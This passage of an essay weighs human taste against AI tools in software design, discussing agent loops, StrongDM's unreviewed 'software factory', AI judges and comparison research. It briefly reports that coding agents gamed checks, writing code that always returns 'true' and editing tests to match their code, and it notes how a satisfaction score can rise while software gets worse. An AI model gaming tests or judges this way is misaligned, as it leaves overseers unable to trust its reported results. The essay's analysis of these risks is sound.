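| Marketing copy | Formulaic and easy to spot | Consumers rated AI copy above that of professional copywriters |
| Music | AI playlists were a novelty | Listeners couldn't tell AI music from human music; AI music makes up over a third of daily uploads on major platforms |
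| Hiring | AI matched keywords in CVs, with known biases | No later example |

Much of this evidence is not about taste. The number of uploads shows how much AI music people make, not whether anyone wants to hear it. If listeners can't tell AI music from human music, then AI can produce a convincing song, but that doesn't show it can pick the best of ten songs. The marketing example is the most relevant, because consumers compared the results.

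Shankar also argues, partly independently of the list, that taste is alpha rather than a moat. In business, a moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy, such as a patent. In finance, alpha is the return an investor earns above the market, and it shrinks as others discover the same strategy. Taste is like alpha, in Shankar's view, because it is worth only as much as it adds to what AI does by default. Suppose a designer picks the better of two pages 80 times in 100 and a model does so 60 times. If the model improves to 75, the designer's advantage falls from 20 picks in 100 to 5, even though her taste hasn't changed.

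He also thinks people with taste help close this gap. Others click on, buy and imitate their work, and some of it ends up in the data that AI companies use to train the next models. Nobody has to explain their taste for this to happen. TikTok, for example, learns what people like from millions of swipes.

Recent evidence suggests that the gap can close quickly. *Squoosh Bench* (Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Squoosh's specialised model correctly predicted the outcomes of 84% of 318 past A/B tests, against 62% for the best general-purpose model tried, though the company was testing its own product.

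Shankar advises people to get their taste into a system before the default catches up. He suggests three methods:

- **A/B interviews.** An AI shows the person two options, critiques both, and asks which they prefer and why. After 10 to 15 rounds, it writes a one-page summary of their taste for use in later work.
- **Ghost writing.** An AI does the same task as the person in the background, with little context. The person compares the two versions, notes what feels wrong in the AI's, and turns those reactions into rules.
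- **External reviews.** Separate agents study feedback or writing from particular people, such as a trusted manager, and review a draft as those people might. Shankar uses this to catch obvious problems before asking for real feedback.

The first two methods partly get round Polanyi's problem of tacit knowledge. But the advice may also speed up the decline Shankar describes. He admits that platforms can use every technique in his essay to collect the same preferences. One reader objected that taste is a feeling that nobody can teach or write down. If so, the interviews won't work, but platforms could still learn from clicks.

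Defenders of taste reply that people keep renewing it. Collin Wilkins says in *Taste Is a Moat* (2026) that taste forms through thousands of small feedback loops with real consequences, such as defending a choice to colleagues. Nguyen adds that good taste changes once everybody shares it, because people get bored and react against it. A model that has learned last year's good taste might therefore produce what people are tired of. Huxiu makes a similar point about new things, which nobody has a system for scoring yet.

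This is a good reply for music, fashion and the look of a brand, but it is less convincing for much ordinary software. Patients won't tire of a clear booking page just because other clinics have similar ones, and the similarity may make it easier to use. A person who has to keep finding a new advantage has something closer to Shankar's alpha than to a moat.

### Whether taste is the right quality

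Other critics accept that people still contribute something important but think "taste" is the wrong name for it. Goedecke (2026), in *You have to beat the models at something*, asks what an engineer offers that an AI model costing about a hundred dollars a month doesn't. He warns against retreating into difficult technical specialities. At the start of 2026, he thought models couldn't make working changes to large codebases, and within months they could.

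Goedecke attributes some of the mistakes that agents still make to ignorance, as when an agent rewrites something the codebase already contains. He attributes others to what he calls paranoia, as when an agent builds a complicated system to avoid data that is ten milliseconds out of date. A clever engineer who had just joined the company might make the same mistakes. Catching them takes deep familiarity with the code and the confidence to tell a persuasive agent that it is wrong. Goedecke doesn't expect AI reviewers to help much, because they also lack that context and tend to find something to criticise, which leads to more unnecessary code.

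His other answer is technical communication. He thinks newer models code better but write worse, partly because a computer can check whether code works but can't easily grade prose.

In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) argues against the idea that engineering is now about taste. He says most of the cost of serious software comes from keeping it reliable, secure and maintainable. He accepts that people needn't read the code of personal tools, prototypes, throwaway programs whose results they can check, or AI that somebody deliberately uses to cause harm. But in healthcare, finance or aviation, where a mistake can kill people or lose money, Ewerlöf, like Ronacher, wants a person who understands the system to be responsible for it. He also claims that coding will be among the last jobs that current language models take over. That is hard to reconcile with the number of GitHub pull requests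 that agents already draft, but his argument about responsibility doesn't depend on it.

*On Product Judgment* describes taste as "vague enough to avoid scrutiny" and proposes product judgement as a replacement. Product judgement means understanding users' problems and their causes well enough to find good solutions reliably, and describing those solutions clearly enough for others to build them. People acquire it through "at bats", meaning repeated exposure to users' problems. The clinic's receptionist, who has spent years hearing why patients phone, might have more product judgement than a designer with a better eye for design.

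Part of this disagreement is only about words. An engineer who knows the codebase can see which of two working changes is better, and that is taste as Goedecke defined it in 2025. *On Product Judgment* mostly objects to the idea that taste is innate, but Graham also thinks designers can improve theirs. Raj Nandan Sharma, who defends taste in *Good Taste the Only Real Moat Left* (2026), concedes that taste alone leaves a person exposed and that the advantage comes from combining it with context and constraints.

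Dooskin's experiment gives this view some support. The practitioners saw only pictures of pages, and the task didn't draw on long experience with those companies' customers. But Microsoft's teams presumably knew their products, and only about a third of their ideas clearly helped. In a fairer test, the team behind each page and a group of outsiders would predict the results of the same A/B tests before the tests ran. If the insiders did much better, companies should worry less about finding people with taste and more about keeping people who know the product.

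Goedecke expects the advantage of knowing a codebase to last until models can learn continuously or take in far more context at once. Ewerlöf's argument has no such time limit, but it is about who is accountable for the software, not who makes the best choices.

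## The case for tools that make the choice themselves

Some programmers have already handed many of these choices to their tools. In an interview published on 2 June 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said he no longer prompts Claude himself. "My job is to write loops," he said. The loops prompt Claude and work out what it should do next. Five days later Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told programmers that they "shouldn't be prompting coding agents anymore" and should design loops to do it. His post had more than eight million views by mid-July (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026, *Loop Engineering*). The programmer Addy Osmani named the practice the day Steinberger posted, in an essay also titled *Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026).

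### How an agent loop works

An agent loop prompts an agent, checks the result and prompts again until it reaches a stopping rule. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, divides a loop into a trigger, a goal, a verification step, a stopping rule and a memory. A loop that looks after the clinic's booking page might have these:

- **Trigger:** a patient reports that a slot disappeared while she was typing her name. (A schedule or a person can also start a loop.)
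- **Goal:** no patient loses a slot within five minutes of choosing it.
- **Verification:** a test has two simulated patients try to take the same slot.
- **Stopping rule:** the loop ends when the test passes, after three rounds without progress, or when it has spent $20. Only the first of these counts as success.
- **Memory:** a file lists what the agent has tried, because the model forgets everything between runs.

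Macedo thinks a loop is worth building only if the result of one round changes what the agent does in the next. Otherwise it is just a scheduled task, and Lulla and colleagues quote some engineers who think most loops are. The simplest version, which Geoffrey Huntley published in July 2025, repeatedly restarts the agent with the same prompt and keeps all progress in files. Osmani's more elaborate loop reads the previous day's test failures and bug reports every morning, has one agent draft each fix and another review it, and leaves whatever it can't handle in his inbox. He separates the two agents because he finds that a model rates its own work too highly.

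Repetition with feedback helps. Andrew Ng reported in March 2024 that GPT-3.5, working in a loop, solved up to 95.1% of a standard set of programming problems, while the stronger GPT-4 solved 67.0% in one attempt. Ng's *Three Key Loops for Building Great Software* (2026) describes an agent that worked for about an hour on a typing app for his daughter, opening the app in a browser several times to check it.

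Neither example required much taste, because a program could check the answer or the agent could see whether the app worked. Macedo ranks checks on five levels: a fixed test; a rule, such as a style checker; evidence from real use, which is reliable but slow; an AI judge, which is a language model that scores the work; and a person's approval. In a public collection of fifty loops, 70% relied mainly on fixed tests or rules, 22% on an AI judge, and one loop on a person. Most of these loops therefore replace human judgement about whether something works, but not about whether one working version is better than another. People still started 78% of the loops by hand.

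Macedo thinks loops should not be used for goals of pure taste, since these have no repeatable check to tell the loop when to stop. Ronacher (2026) is wary of loops for other reasons, but argues in *The Coming Loop* that the signal need not be objective, as long as it is useful enough to drive another round. If he is right, an AI judge with mediocre taste could still improve a page for a while, though nobody should trust it to recognise the best version.

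Loops are still rare in public projects. Lulla and colleagues searched 36,487 open-source projects in August 2026 and confirmed loops in 217 of them, or 0.6%. Most of these loops reviewed pull requests. The search could not detect loops on programmers' own machines or inside companies, so the real share is probably higher. The researchers also found no systematic evidence that loops deliver the claimed benefits. The most impressive numbers, such as 1,300 agent-written pull requests a week at the payments company Stripe, come from people describing their own systems. A loop can also fail without an obvious sign. One project's log listed 6,290 runs of a loop for sorting bug reports, but the agent had not started in any of the runs that the researchers checked.

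### StrongDM's software factory

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes an AI team at StrongDM, which makes software that controls who can use a company's systems. McCarthy, Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan started the team in July 2025 to see how far they could get without writing any code by hand. They went further than most, and their rules eventually forbade people to review code as well.

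The agents soon found shortcuts. A program that always returns "true" will pass a narrow test, for example, and an agent that can edit the tests can change them to match its code. The team responded by building a process that goes roughly like this:

1. People write a specification and a set of scenarios. Each scenario is a story about a user who does something from start to finish.
2. They usually keep the scenarios outside the codebase, as a teacher keeps exam questions from students, so that agents can't write code just to pass them.
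3. Agents write the software.
4. Simulated users work through the scenarios.
5. An AI judge decides whether each run would probably satisfy the user. The *satisfaction* score is the share of runs that would.
6. The results go back to the agents, and the loop continues until the held-out scenarios "pass (and stay passing)", as StrongDM's *The Principles* puts it.

StrongDM's software has to work with services such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs, which limit how often a customer can use them. So the agents built working copies of six services. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team could then run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous to cause on the real services. Taylor said each copy had to work with the popular public code libraries that programmers use to connect to the original. That is a sensible target, but a copy can still differ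 from the original in behaviour those libraries never rely on.

Dan Shapiro proposed a scale for this kind of work a few weeks before McCarthy's account appeared. Willison (2026) summarises its six levels, numbered zero to five, in *The Five Levels*.

| Level | Shapiro's name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Accepts or copies snippets |
| 1 | The coding intern | Hands over unimportant code and reviews all of it |
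| 2 | The junior developer | Works alongside the model and reads every line |
| 3 | The developer | Reviews code full time while AI writes most of it |
| 4 | The engineering team | Works on specifications and plans while agents do the rest |
| 5 | The dark software factory | Designs the system that turns specifications into software, and reads no code |

"Dark" refers to factories that run with the lights off because robots don't need to see. StrongDM's team was at level 5, and Weber's grading program was probably at level 4. Cherny's team is not quite at level 5 either. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code by hand'* that a group of Claudes reviews each change at Anthropic, but a person still approves it.

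Shapiro's scale mostly measures how much code people read, which is separate from who decides what is good. The clinic's manager could read none of the code and still use her own taste to choose among the six pages, while a programmer who reads every line might let a model pick the design.

### Why people might let the tool choose

Agents write code faster than people can read it. At 300 lines an hour, reading the 420,000 lines of product code from Davis's twelve-week project would take 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. In Cherny's favourite example, which is more extreme, Jarred Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in a different language in six days. Cherny put the time for a human team at about a year. Lichtenberg adds that Sumner created Bun and knows it better than anyone, so few others could supervise such a rewrite as well. A team that insists on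 reading everything has to slow its agents to reading speed and so gives up much of their value.

Machine checks also don't get tired, so they can run on every change. At the 2× company, people ended up reviewing only 68% of pull requests. To illustrate with invented catch rates, suppose the reviewers caught 95% of the faults in those, while a machine check caught 80% of the faults in all pull requests. The reviewers would have caught only about 65% of all faults, so the machine check would have done better despite being less accurate. However, a machine check tends to miss the same kind of fault every time, while two tired reviewers will miss different things.

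Defenders of factories also point out that people still set the goals. StrongDM wrote on its company blog that humans define what the system should do, which situations it must handle and which constraints matter, and agents then take over. StrongDM's *Techniques* recommends separating interactive work, where people are still working out what they want, from fully specified work. On this view, a factory moves editorial judgement to the start of the process.

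How much judgement people exercise under StrongDM's principles depends on how much they write down. The principles allow a project to begin from a few sentences or a screenshot. The clinic manager's paragraph would be enough to start one, but it didn't settle any of the differences among the six pages. If she writes nothing more, the agents make those choices, even though she set the goal.

### Putting taste into the machine beforehand

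People can express their taste before a tool makes choices for them. They can write a specification of what they want, a rubric (a list of criteria with scoring instructions) for an AI judge to apply, or a file of instructions on how the agent should work. Claude Code, for example, reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session.

In October 2026, the software engineer Cindy Sridharan described having Claude read her favourite programming books and blogs, the best open-source projects, and the code of the engineers she most respects. She reported that, with proper instructions and context, Claude now writes better code than she does almost every time. Many people replied that the exercise was useless because the model had already read all of it.

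Calçado (2026), in *Every Trick in the Book*, thinks they missed the point. A model may have learned every documented way to connect a program to a database, but good programming books contradict each other, so it still has to choose one for this program. Without guidance, models usually copy what the project already does or write the simplest thing that works. But the existing code may be something the team has spent years trying to get rid of, and the simplest way to fetch a web page may lack protections that the team built into a tool the agent hasn't found. Calçado describes instructions to agents as taste "made actionable in a particular context". In this view, Sridharan's reading list matters because it tells the model which books to follow when they disagree.

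A tool can get its instructions without anyone having to explain their taste. In 2024, Calçado's firm helped a start-up build a code review tool that could infer a team's preferences from its old review comments and from which suggestions its engineers had accepted or rejected. This partly avoids Polanyi's problem, though the tool would also learn the team's bad habits.

There is little evidence that instruction files help. Lulla and colleagues cite one study that associated them with faster runs and less output from the model, and another that found running costs more than 20% higher and no gain in task success. Success on such tasks usually means passing tests, so we can't learn much about taste from either result. Sridharan's report is more relevant, but it is one person's opinion of her own set-up.

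An instruction file also preserves its author's mistakes. In WorkOS's *Key takeaways from Boris Cherny on building Claude Code* (2026), Cherny recalls that he used to ban classes, a common way of organising code, from Claude Code. His engineers added them at weekends and he removed them on Mondays. Then Claude began writing classes too, and the results were fine, or even better. He concluded that his rule had been just an opinion, though the model was improving at the same time, so the classes may not explain the results. If he had put the ban in an instruction file, agents would have obeyed it, and he might never have found out that it was unnecessary.

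Cherny expects product taste to go the same way. Hundreds of Claudes already read user feedback for his team and suggest what to build. In June he thought most of their ideas were bad, but he expected most to be good within months.

### What a satisfaction score measures

A factory's score is only as good as its judge. Imagine that an AI judge passes 98% of the runs that would really satisfy a user and also passes 60% of those that wouldn't. (These numbers are invented.) The factory reports a satisfaction score of 92%. If *g* is the true share of good runs, then:

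0.98*g* + 0.60(1 − *g*) = 0.92

Solving this gives *g* = 0.32 / 0.38, or about 84%. Out of 1,000 runs, about 842 were good and 158 were bad, but the judge passed 95 of the bad ones. The team sees 80 failures, 17 of which are good runs that the judge rejected. With this judge, software whose runs were all bad would still score 60%.

If the judge's error rate were steady, the team could correct for it by having people label a few hundred runs, measuring how often the judge agrees with them, and adjusting the score. But the agents keep changing the software in response to the score, and this can change the error rate. If a new version satisfies only 80% of users but fails in more convincing ways, so that the judge now passes 85% of the bad runs, its score will be 95%, three points higher than before, even though the software is worse. Hiding the scenarios from the agents reduces this risk, but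 each set of results they receive reveals something about the scenarios. People therefore have to keep checking the judge, which uses some of the human judgement that the factory was supposed to save.

The clinic has a different problem. All six pages let patients book an appointment, so they might all get about the same satisfaction score. To pick one, the tool needs a criterion, and the manager could reasonably choose any of these:

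| Criterion | Likely winner |
|---|---|
| Fewest steps to an appointment | The page with the next three free times |
| Widest choice of dates | The monthly calendar |
| Doctors know the most before the visit | The page that asks for the reason first |
| Fewest patients give up without reaching the clinic | The page with the phone number at the top |

If the manager wants the receptionist to get fewer calls, the last page may rank lowest. So the manager more or less chooses the page when she chooses the criterion, perhaps without realising it. If she combines several criteria, she has to decide how many extra phone calls are worth one better-informed doctor. In the tool's favour, the doctors and the receptionist can argue about a written criterion, which is harder to do with one person's feeling that a page looks right. The tool can also apply the criterion to every later change.

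A large online shop could have the tool test all six pages on real users instead of relying on taste, but the clinic has too few visitors to do this quickly. Suppose it wants to detect an increase from 90% to 93% in the share of patients who finish booking. For an 80% chance of detecting it, about 1,350 patients would have to use each page. With six pages and 30 visitors a day, the test would take 270 working days, and by then the clinic might want a different page. Small organisations will often have to choose before they have results, whether a person or a tool makes the choice.

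### Code that people care about

Ronacher has had little success with loops for code he cares about. He wants to be able to explain his software to another person without first asking a machine. He also thinks current models write overly defensive code. When something fails, they add a workaround, whereas a good engineer would redesign the program so the failure couldn't happen. Each round of a loop may add another workaround, making the program seem more robust but harder for people to understand. In June 2026 he thought agents working alone for half an hour were producing worse code than he got the previous autumn, when people intervened more often.

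He is happy to use loops elsewhere. They work well for translating a program into another language, searching for ways to make it faster, and looking for security holes. In those tasks the agent either transforms existing code or produces something nobody has to keep.

A defender of loops could reply that users don't care what the code looks like, and Ronacher himself asks whether the code's appearance matters if users are happy. Cherny's experience with classes supports that reply. But Ronacher's complaint is partly practical, because he worries about whether people will be able to fix the software later. If only machines could fix it, the team would be in trouble if those machines became too expensive or unavailable. He still doesn't think programmers can simply opt out, because attackers will run loops against their software regardless, and defenders will probably need loops to keep up.

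The best example of the danger is the experience of Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, who ran a software factory for about four months in which nobody read the code. Osmani (2026) recounts in *Software Factories, Light and Dark* that it ended in a serious failure, and that finding the cause took painstaking manual debugging. On Heavybit's *Ep. #12, The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, Horthy discusses why models do well on tasks with clear limits but struggle with the long-term effects of design decisions. His company sells tools for people who work alongside agents, so he has a commercial reason to think factories need people. This is also only one project, and it used models from early or mid-2026 at the latest.

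Osmani concludes from this that he would let a loop run without anyone reading its output only if its check is easy to run, frequent and hard to fake. That includes Horthy's nightly loop, which fixes one kind of untidy code and opens one small pull request, but not logins, billing or anything that will shape years of later work. In Osmani (2026), *Practical Loop Engineering*, he describes working this way himself, delegating fully only where he knows exactly when the agent should stop. Under this rule, tools that replace judgement can do a lot of checking but very little choosing, because an easy check can rarely identify the better of two good designs.

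### Proof, cost and responsibility

The programmer Simon Willison visited StrongDM's team in October 2025 and was impressed. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code* (Willison, 2026), he asks how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the code and the tests. He thinks hidden scenarios are a promising answer because they imitate an outside testing team, which is expensive but effective at finding faults. Still, he was struck that the team was building security software, the last thing he would have expected anyone to make from unreviewed code.

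Willison's main doubt was about money. McCarthy suggested that a factory has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer. Willison put that at $20,000 a month and wrote that the method interested him much less at that price. Cherny answers such complaints by comparing the bill with the cost of engineers doing the same work. There may also be a cheaper way. Davis's professor spent only $2,000 on coding agents in twelve weeks, although he didn't run simulated users day and night.

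McCarthy's account gives no satisfaction scores, defect rates or comparison with an ordinary team. AI Engineer's reference page *Software Factories* therefore treats it as one way to divide the work of checking, not as proof that factories improve quality in general.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises the question of who is responsible if an access system fails because of an error that no person saw. It could be the engineer who designed the factory, the company that supplied the model, or the company that sold the product, and better testing might not settle which. Customers would struggle to judge the risk in advance, because no standard exists for a sufficient satisfaction score. The article also warns that the agent writing the code and the model judging it may share blind spots, which would raise the share of bad runs that pass in the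 arithmetic above.

A factory could use a different company's model as the judge and have people write the scenarios, which should reduce the overlap but not remove it. The seller could take responsibility by accepting liability for whatever the factory ships. The Stanford article describes a possible warranty that depends on satisfaction scores or on how closely the simulated services match the real ones, but notes that nobody has offered one. Insurers don't yet know how to price it.

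One commercial response is to bring a person back at the end. Delinea, an identity security company, completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March 2026, according to *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026). Two weeks later, Delinea and Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, announced a product that pauses a software factory before a risky step, such as releasing software to customers, until a particular person approves it with a key. The approval identifies the person but doesn't establish that they understood what they were approving, and somebody who approves changes all day may stop checking them.

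The three people who built StrongDM's factory have moved to other companies but are still pursuing the idea. According to Commoncog's *Software Dark Factory Q&A* (2026), Taylor and Chauhan had co-founded Dark Factory Inc., which builds software for customers, by June 2026. McCarthy now runs a company called Diffusion and works on factories for "high-consequence settings", according to his speaker profile on the conference site Sched. It is unclear whether Delinea still builds StrongDM's products without anyone reading the code.

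## The case for tools that help a person choose

Users of Impeccable, an open-source set of design instructions for coding agents, regularly ask for an automatic mode that picks the design commands for them. Its creator, Paul Bakaus, refuses to add one. "There is no auto, and there will be no auto," he says in Latent Space's *Skill engineering and the case against one-shot AI design*. He is also "squarely against" software factories. He wants agents to do most of the work on an interface while people steer them.

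### Steering with a designer's words

Impeccable began as an extension of a skill file from Anthropic and now has 23 commands. A person can tell the agent to make part of a page "bolder", "quieter" or "denser", and the skill explains what a designer would mean by that. Without it, Bakaus says, a model asked for a bolder page may add gradients, neon effects or glass-like surfaces. Impeccable directs the agent instead to hierarchy (what a reader notices first), scale and more decisive typography. Its documentation gives quite specific instructions, such as making main headlines grow with the window from 48 to 96 pixels at a browser's usual settings, or larger still.

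The documentation also covers when not to use a command. Boldness suits marketing pages, but Impeccable's site advises making dashboards, settings and forms legible instead. The clinic's manager might not have known that she shouldn't ask for "bolder" on the booking page, which is a form.

In live mode, the user selects a section of the running page and requests several alternatives. According to Impeccable, the agent makes them as real edits to the project's code rather than mock-ups, and writes the accepted one into the source file. The person ranks the options and decides what to keep.

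Impeccable still makes some choices for its users, because Bakaus decided what "bolder" means. He says that if everybody uses the same skill for design work, everything ends up looking the same. That applies to his own skill too, though a user who picks commands one at a time has more chances to depart from his choices.

Bakaus has seen designers get much better results than engineers from the same model, which he attributes to designers having the vocabulary to say what they want. Impeccable gives everyone else these words as a list of commands. But designers may also be better at rejecting bad results, which a list of commands can't teach. Bakaus expected most users to be engineers, but he now estimates that at least half are designers, who presumably knew the words already. He thinks they use the tool to move into working with code.

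He would like AI to produce the first 80% of a design quickly, including a competent layout and a basic implementation. A person would then own the last 20%, which depends on taste, context and a point of view. The percentages are rough, but a more serious problem is that some of the most important choices come early. Whether the clinic's patients see a monthly calendar or the next three free times is part of the layout, so a manager who takes over for the last 20% may end up polishing a page whose basic idea she never chose.

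Bakaus wants to keep people involved partly for the sake of quality. Models and skills tend to converge on one style, and a person can steer the work away from it. People also need controls that suit the change they are making. A command may be the best way to change the feel of a section, whereas dragging an element is quicker for a small change in spacing. These reasons would be much weaker if a tool could vary its own designs and choose well among them.

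His other reason is that "people need purpose" and feel more ownership of a product when they have worked on it with the agent. This would be true even if the machine had perfect taste. But it gives the clinic's patients no reason to prefer the manager's choice, and evidently not everyone who keeps asking for an automatic mode wants to be involved. Perhaps they want to be involved in work they care about, but not in making a settings page.

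### Which decisions people want to keep

Kief Morris, a cloud specialist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends that people spend less time on individual results. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) separates a "why loop", in which people turn ideas into software and revise the ideas, from a "how loop", which produces the code, tests and specifications along the way. Some people stay outside the how loop and let agents run it, while others work inside it and inspect every line, which makes them a bottleneck. Morris recommends working "on the loop", which means building and managing the specifications, checks and guidance that the agents follow.

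A person in the loop fixes an unsatisfactory result, while a person on the loop changes whatever produced it. Davis's professor worked on the loop when he turned failures into rules. Morris would eventually let agents recommend improvements to their own instructions and score them, and people could have improvements with certain scores approved automatically. He suspects that standard, frequently repeated work will then look much as if people had left the loop.

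Rules help less with a decision that comes up only once. The clinic has one booking page, and the manager has to choose it before she knows what the rules should be.

Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026), in *What Should I Do?*, asked developers where they would draw the line. In 2025, 860 developers at Microsoft described where they wanted AI to play the biggest role and what they didn't want it to handle. The researchers turned the answers into 35 guidelines and waited a year to see whether they would last. Then 258 other developers, at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer, rated the guidelines for their kind of work. Leaving out "unsure" answers, they wanted to adopt a guideline 89% of the time. These are some of the guidelines on which they differed most and least:

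| AI's role | Task | Want to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work | Routine tasks that people can verify, with a plan they can review | 97% |
| Does the work | Status reports and work items, with every change easy to undo | 92% |
| Shows material for a decision | Design alternatives and their trade-offs | 95% |
| Shows material for a decision | Consequential code changes, which wait for a person's approval | 94% |
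| Stays out | Consequential design decisions, such as architecture or unstated requirements | 84% |
| Stays out | Certifying the quality of its own output | 83% |
| Has a limited role | Strategy, agreement among stakeholders and work on relationships | 71% |
| Has a limited role | Mentoring | 61% |

Developers said they use the guideline on design alternatives by having AI generate several options with trade-offs and then choosing among them, much as the clinic's manager might. The guideline on unstated requirements is harder to follow. Her paragraph left nearly everything unstated, so an agent that obeyed the guideline strictly would have to ask her questions before making any page. Almost all developers (98%) wanted AI to ask for clarification when context is missing. An agent can also find out what she wants by showing her several versions.

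The survey is good evidence of what these developers want, but it didn't measure whether following the guidelines improves software. Only 8.3% of the Microsoft developers invited to the second round responded, and Pfizer was the only one of the five other companies the researchers approached that took part. Some respondents wanted to hand more over to AI. One thought it could make logistical decisions much better, leaving him the creative work.

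### Seeing options together

The argument that assisting tools improve people's choices, and don't just please them, depends heavily on how comparing options affects judgement. Psychologists have known since the 1990s that people can prefer option A when they see A and B separately, but prefer B when they see the two together.

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the new-looking one or $20 for the torn one. Those who saw both offered an average of $19 for the new-looking one and $27 for the torn one.

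Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but everyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect, so the cover dominates their judgement when they see only one dictionary. Seeing both dictionaries together makes the number of entries meaningful.

He then used this idea to predict a reversal in hiring. Students imagined that they needed a programmer for a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, report the salaries that the students offered:

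| Candidate | Seen alone | Seen together |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | $26,800 | $33,200 |
| 10 programs, grade average 4.9 | $32,700 | $31,200 |

Students who saw one candidate also rated how well they could judge each number, from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea). Their ratings averaged 3.7 for the grades and 2.1 for the programs, which is consistent with the explanation.

How hard a quality is to judge depends on what the person already knows. Hsee and colleagues give the example of two applicants who score 610 and 590 on an admissions test. An evaluator who sees only one applicant and knows nothing about the test will give roughly the same rating to either. If she knows that the average is 600, one looks good and the other bad, but if the average is 500, both look good. If she knows the best and worst possible scores, her rating rises steadily with the score, and faster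 when the range is narrow. When she sees both applicants together, she rates the one with 610 higher in every case.

Some qualities of a booking page are easy to judge on their own, and others are easier to judge by comparison. A manager can see at once whether a page looks tidy, but she probably can't tell whether seven steps to book an appointment is a lot until she tries a page with four. An expert who has watched hundreds of people book appointments might not need the second page, so comparison should help beginners most.

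The strongest evidence that comparing options can improve people's judgement, rather than just change it, comes from Hsee (1998). When people saw only one of two dinner sets, a set of 24 intact pieces seemed better than a set with 31 intact pieces, including the same 24, and a few broken ones. The larger set is at least as good, since a buyer can throw the broken pieces away, and people recognised this when they saw both sets together.

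Most choices aren't so clear. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) repeats an example collected by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which one candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction, and another would create 1,000 jobs and has no convictions. People tend to prefer the first when they compare the two and the second when they see each alone, and it isn't obvious which judgement is the mistake.

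Comparison can also exaggerate differences that users will never notice, because the manager sees several pages and each patient sees only one. *General Evaluability Theory*, a later extension of Hsee's work, examines when people mispredict how much a difference will matter to themselves or others. A sensible precaution is to watch a patient use the chosen page without seeing the others.

### The parallel-prototyping experiment

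In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (2010), Dow, Glassco and colleagues tested whether working on several designs at once leads to better ones. Thirty-three people, mostly students and none of them professional designers, each made five draft web advertisements for a design magazine and then a final one. The 17 in the serial group received feedback after each draft. The 16 in the parallel group made three drafts, received feedback on all three, then made two more and received feedback on both. Everyone had ten minutes to make each draft and received three statements about design principles as feedback on it.

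The researchers ran all 33 final ads on MySpace for 15 days. Four of the magazine's editors and three advertising professionals rated the ads without knowing which group had made them. Online workers rated how similar each participant's six ads were to one another.

| Measure | Parallel | Serial |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per million showings, first five days | 551 | 326 |
| Clicks per million showings, all 15 days | 445 | 398 |
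| Expert rating, out of 50 | 24.4 | 21.7 |
| Similarity of a person's own ads, up to 7 | 2.78 | 3.25 |
| Rise in confidence, on a 20-point scale | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The parallel group did better on everything, but its advantage in clicks is less certain. It comes from the first five days, when MySpace was showing all the ads about equally often and the group got 44 clicks against 26. A simple test suggests that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the 15-day totals about one time in five. Dow and colleagues did find a significant difference when they compared the ads' click rates over the whole campaign and allowed for their makers' creativity scores. Some prior design experience also made a larger difference to the experts' scores than working in parallel did, at 4.7 points against 2.7.

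It is also unclear why the method helped. People with more varied drafts didn't get more clicks or higher ratings, which counts against the natural explanation that parallel work improved the ads by making drafts more varied. Dow and colleagues also suggest that people in the parallel group learned design principles from seeing feedback on several drafts together, and that they took criticism better. Eight of the 17 people in the serial group saw the feedback as negative, while nobody in the parallel group did, perhaps because people with only one design take criticism of it personally.

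Seeing several versions may also help the people giving the criticism. Dow and colleagues cite a study by Tohidi and colleagues, which found that users held back harsh comments when they saw a single prototype and were more critical when they saw several. The clinic's patients like their doctors, so they would probably be polite about a booking page if it were the only one they saw.

A later experiment with physical designs, *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design*, also found that parallel work led to more success, more confidence and wider exploration. Participants were largely unaware of these benefits, so people may not ask for several versions even when they would help.

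In Dow's experiment, expert ratings of the ads were almost unrelated to their clicks, which is a problem for anyone who wants to define good design by expert opinion. One ad from the serial group ranked fourth in clicks but 32nd out of 33 with the experts. It didn't mention the magazine, so it may have brought in visitors who had no interest in it.

The participants also made their own drafts. A person who receives six pages from an agent can compare them but gets no practice in making them, and may learn less about why one design works.

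### Interfaces that offer several AI-made versions

Recent research tools try to make it easier for people to compare alternatives. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) reviews this work and quotes a warning that current chat interfaces lead users to "rapid convergence on a limited set of ideas". Some newer interfaces show many outputs for browsing, some let people adjust alternatives side by side, and others group outputs by the settings that produced them or by the user's own written criteria.

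An early example is *DynEx* (Ma, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2024), from Columbia University. Users work through a structured table of design choices before a model writes any code. The model then builds the prototype in steps, and the user tests and approves each one. Ten experts explored more designs with it, but we can't learn much from a group that small about whether their final choices were better.

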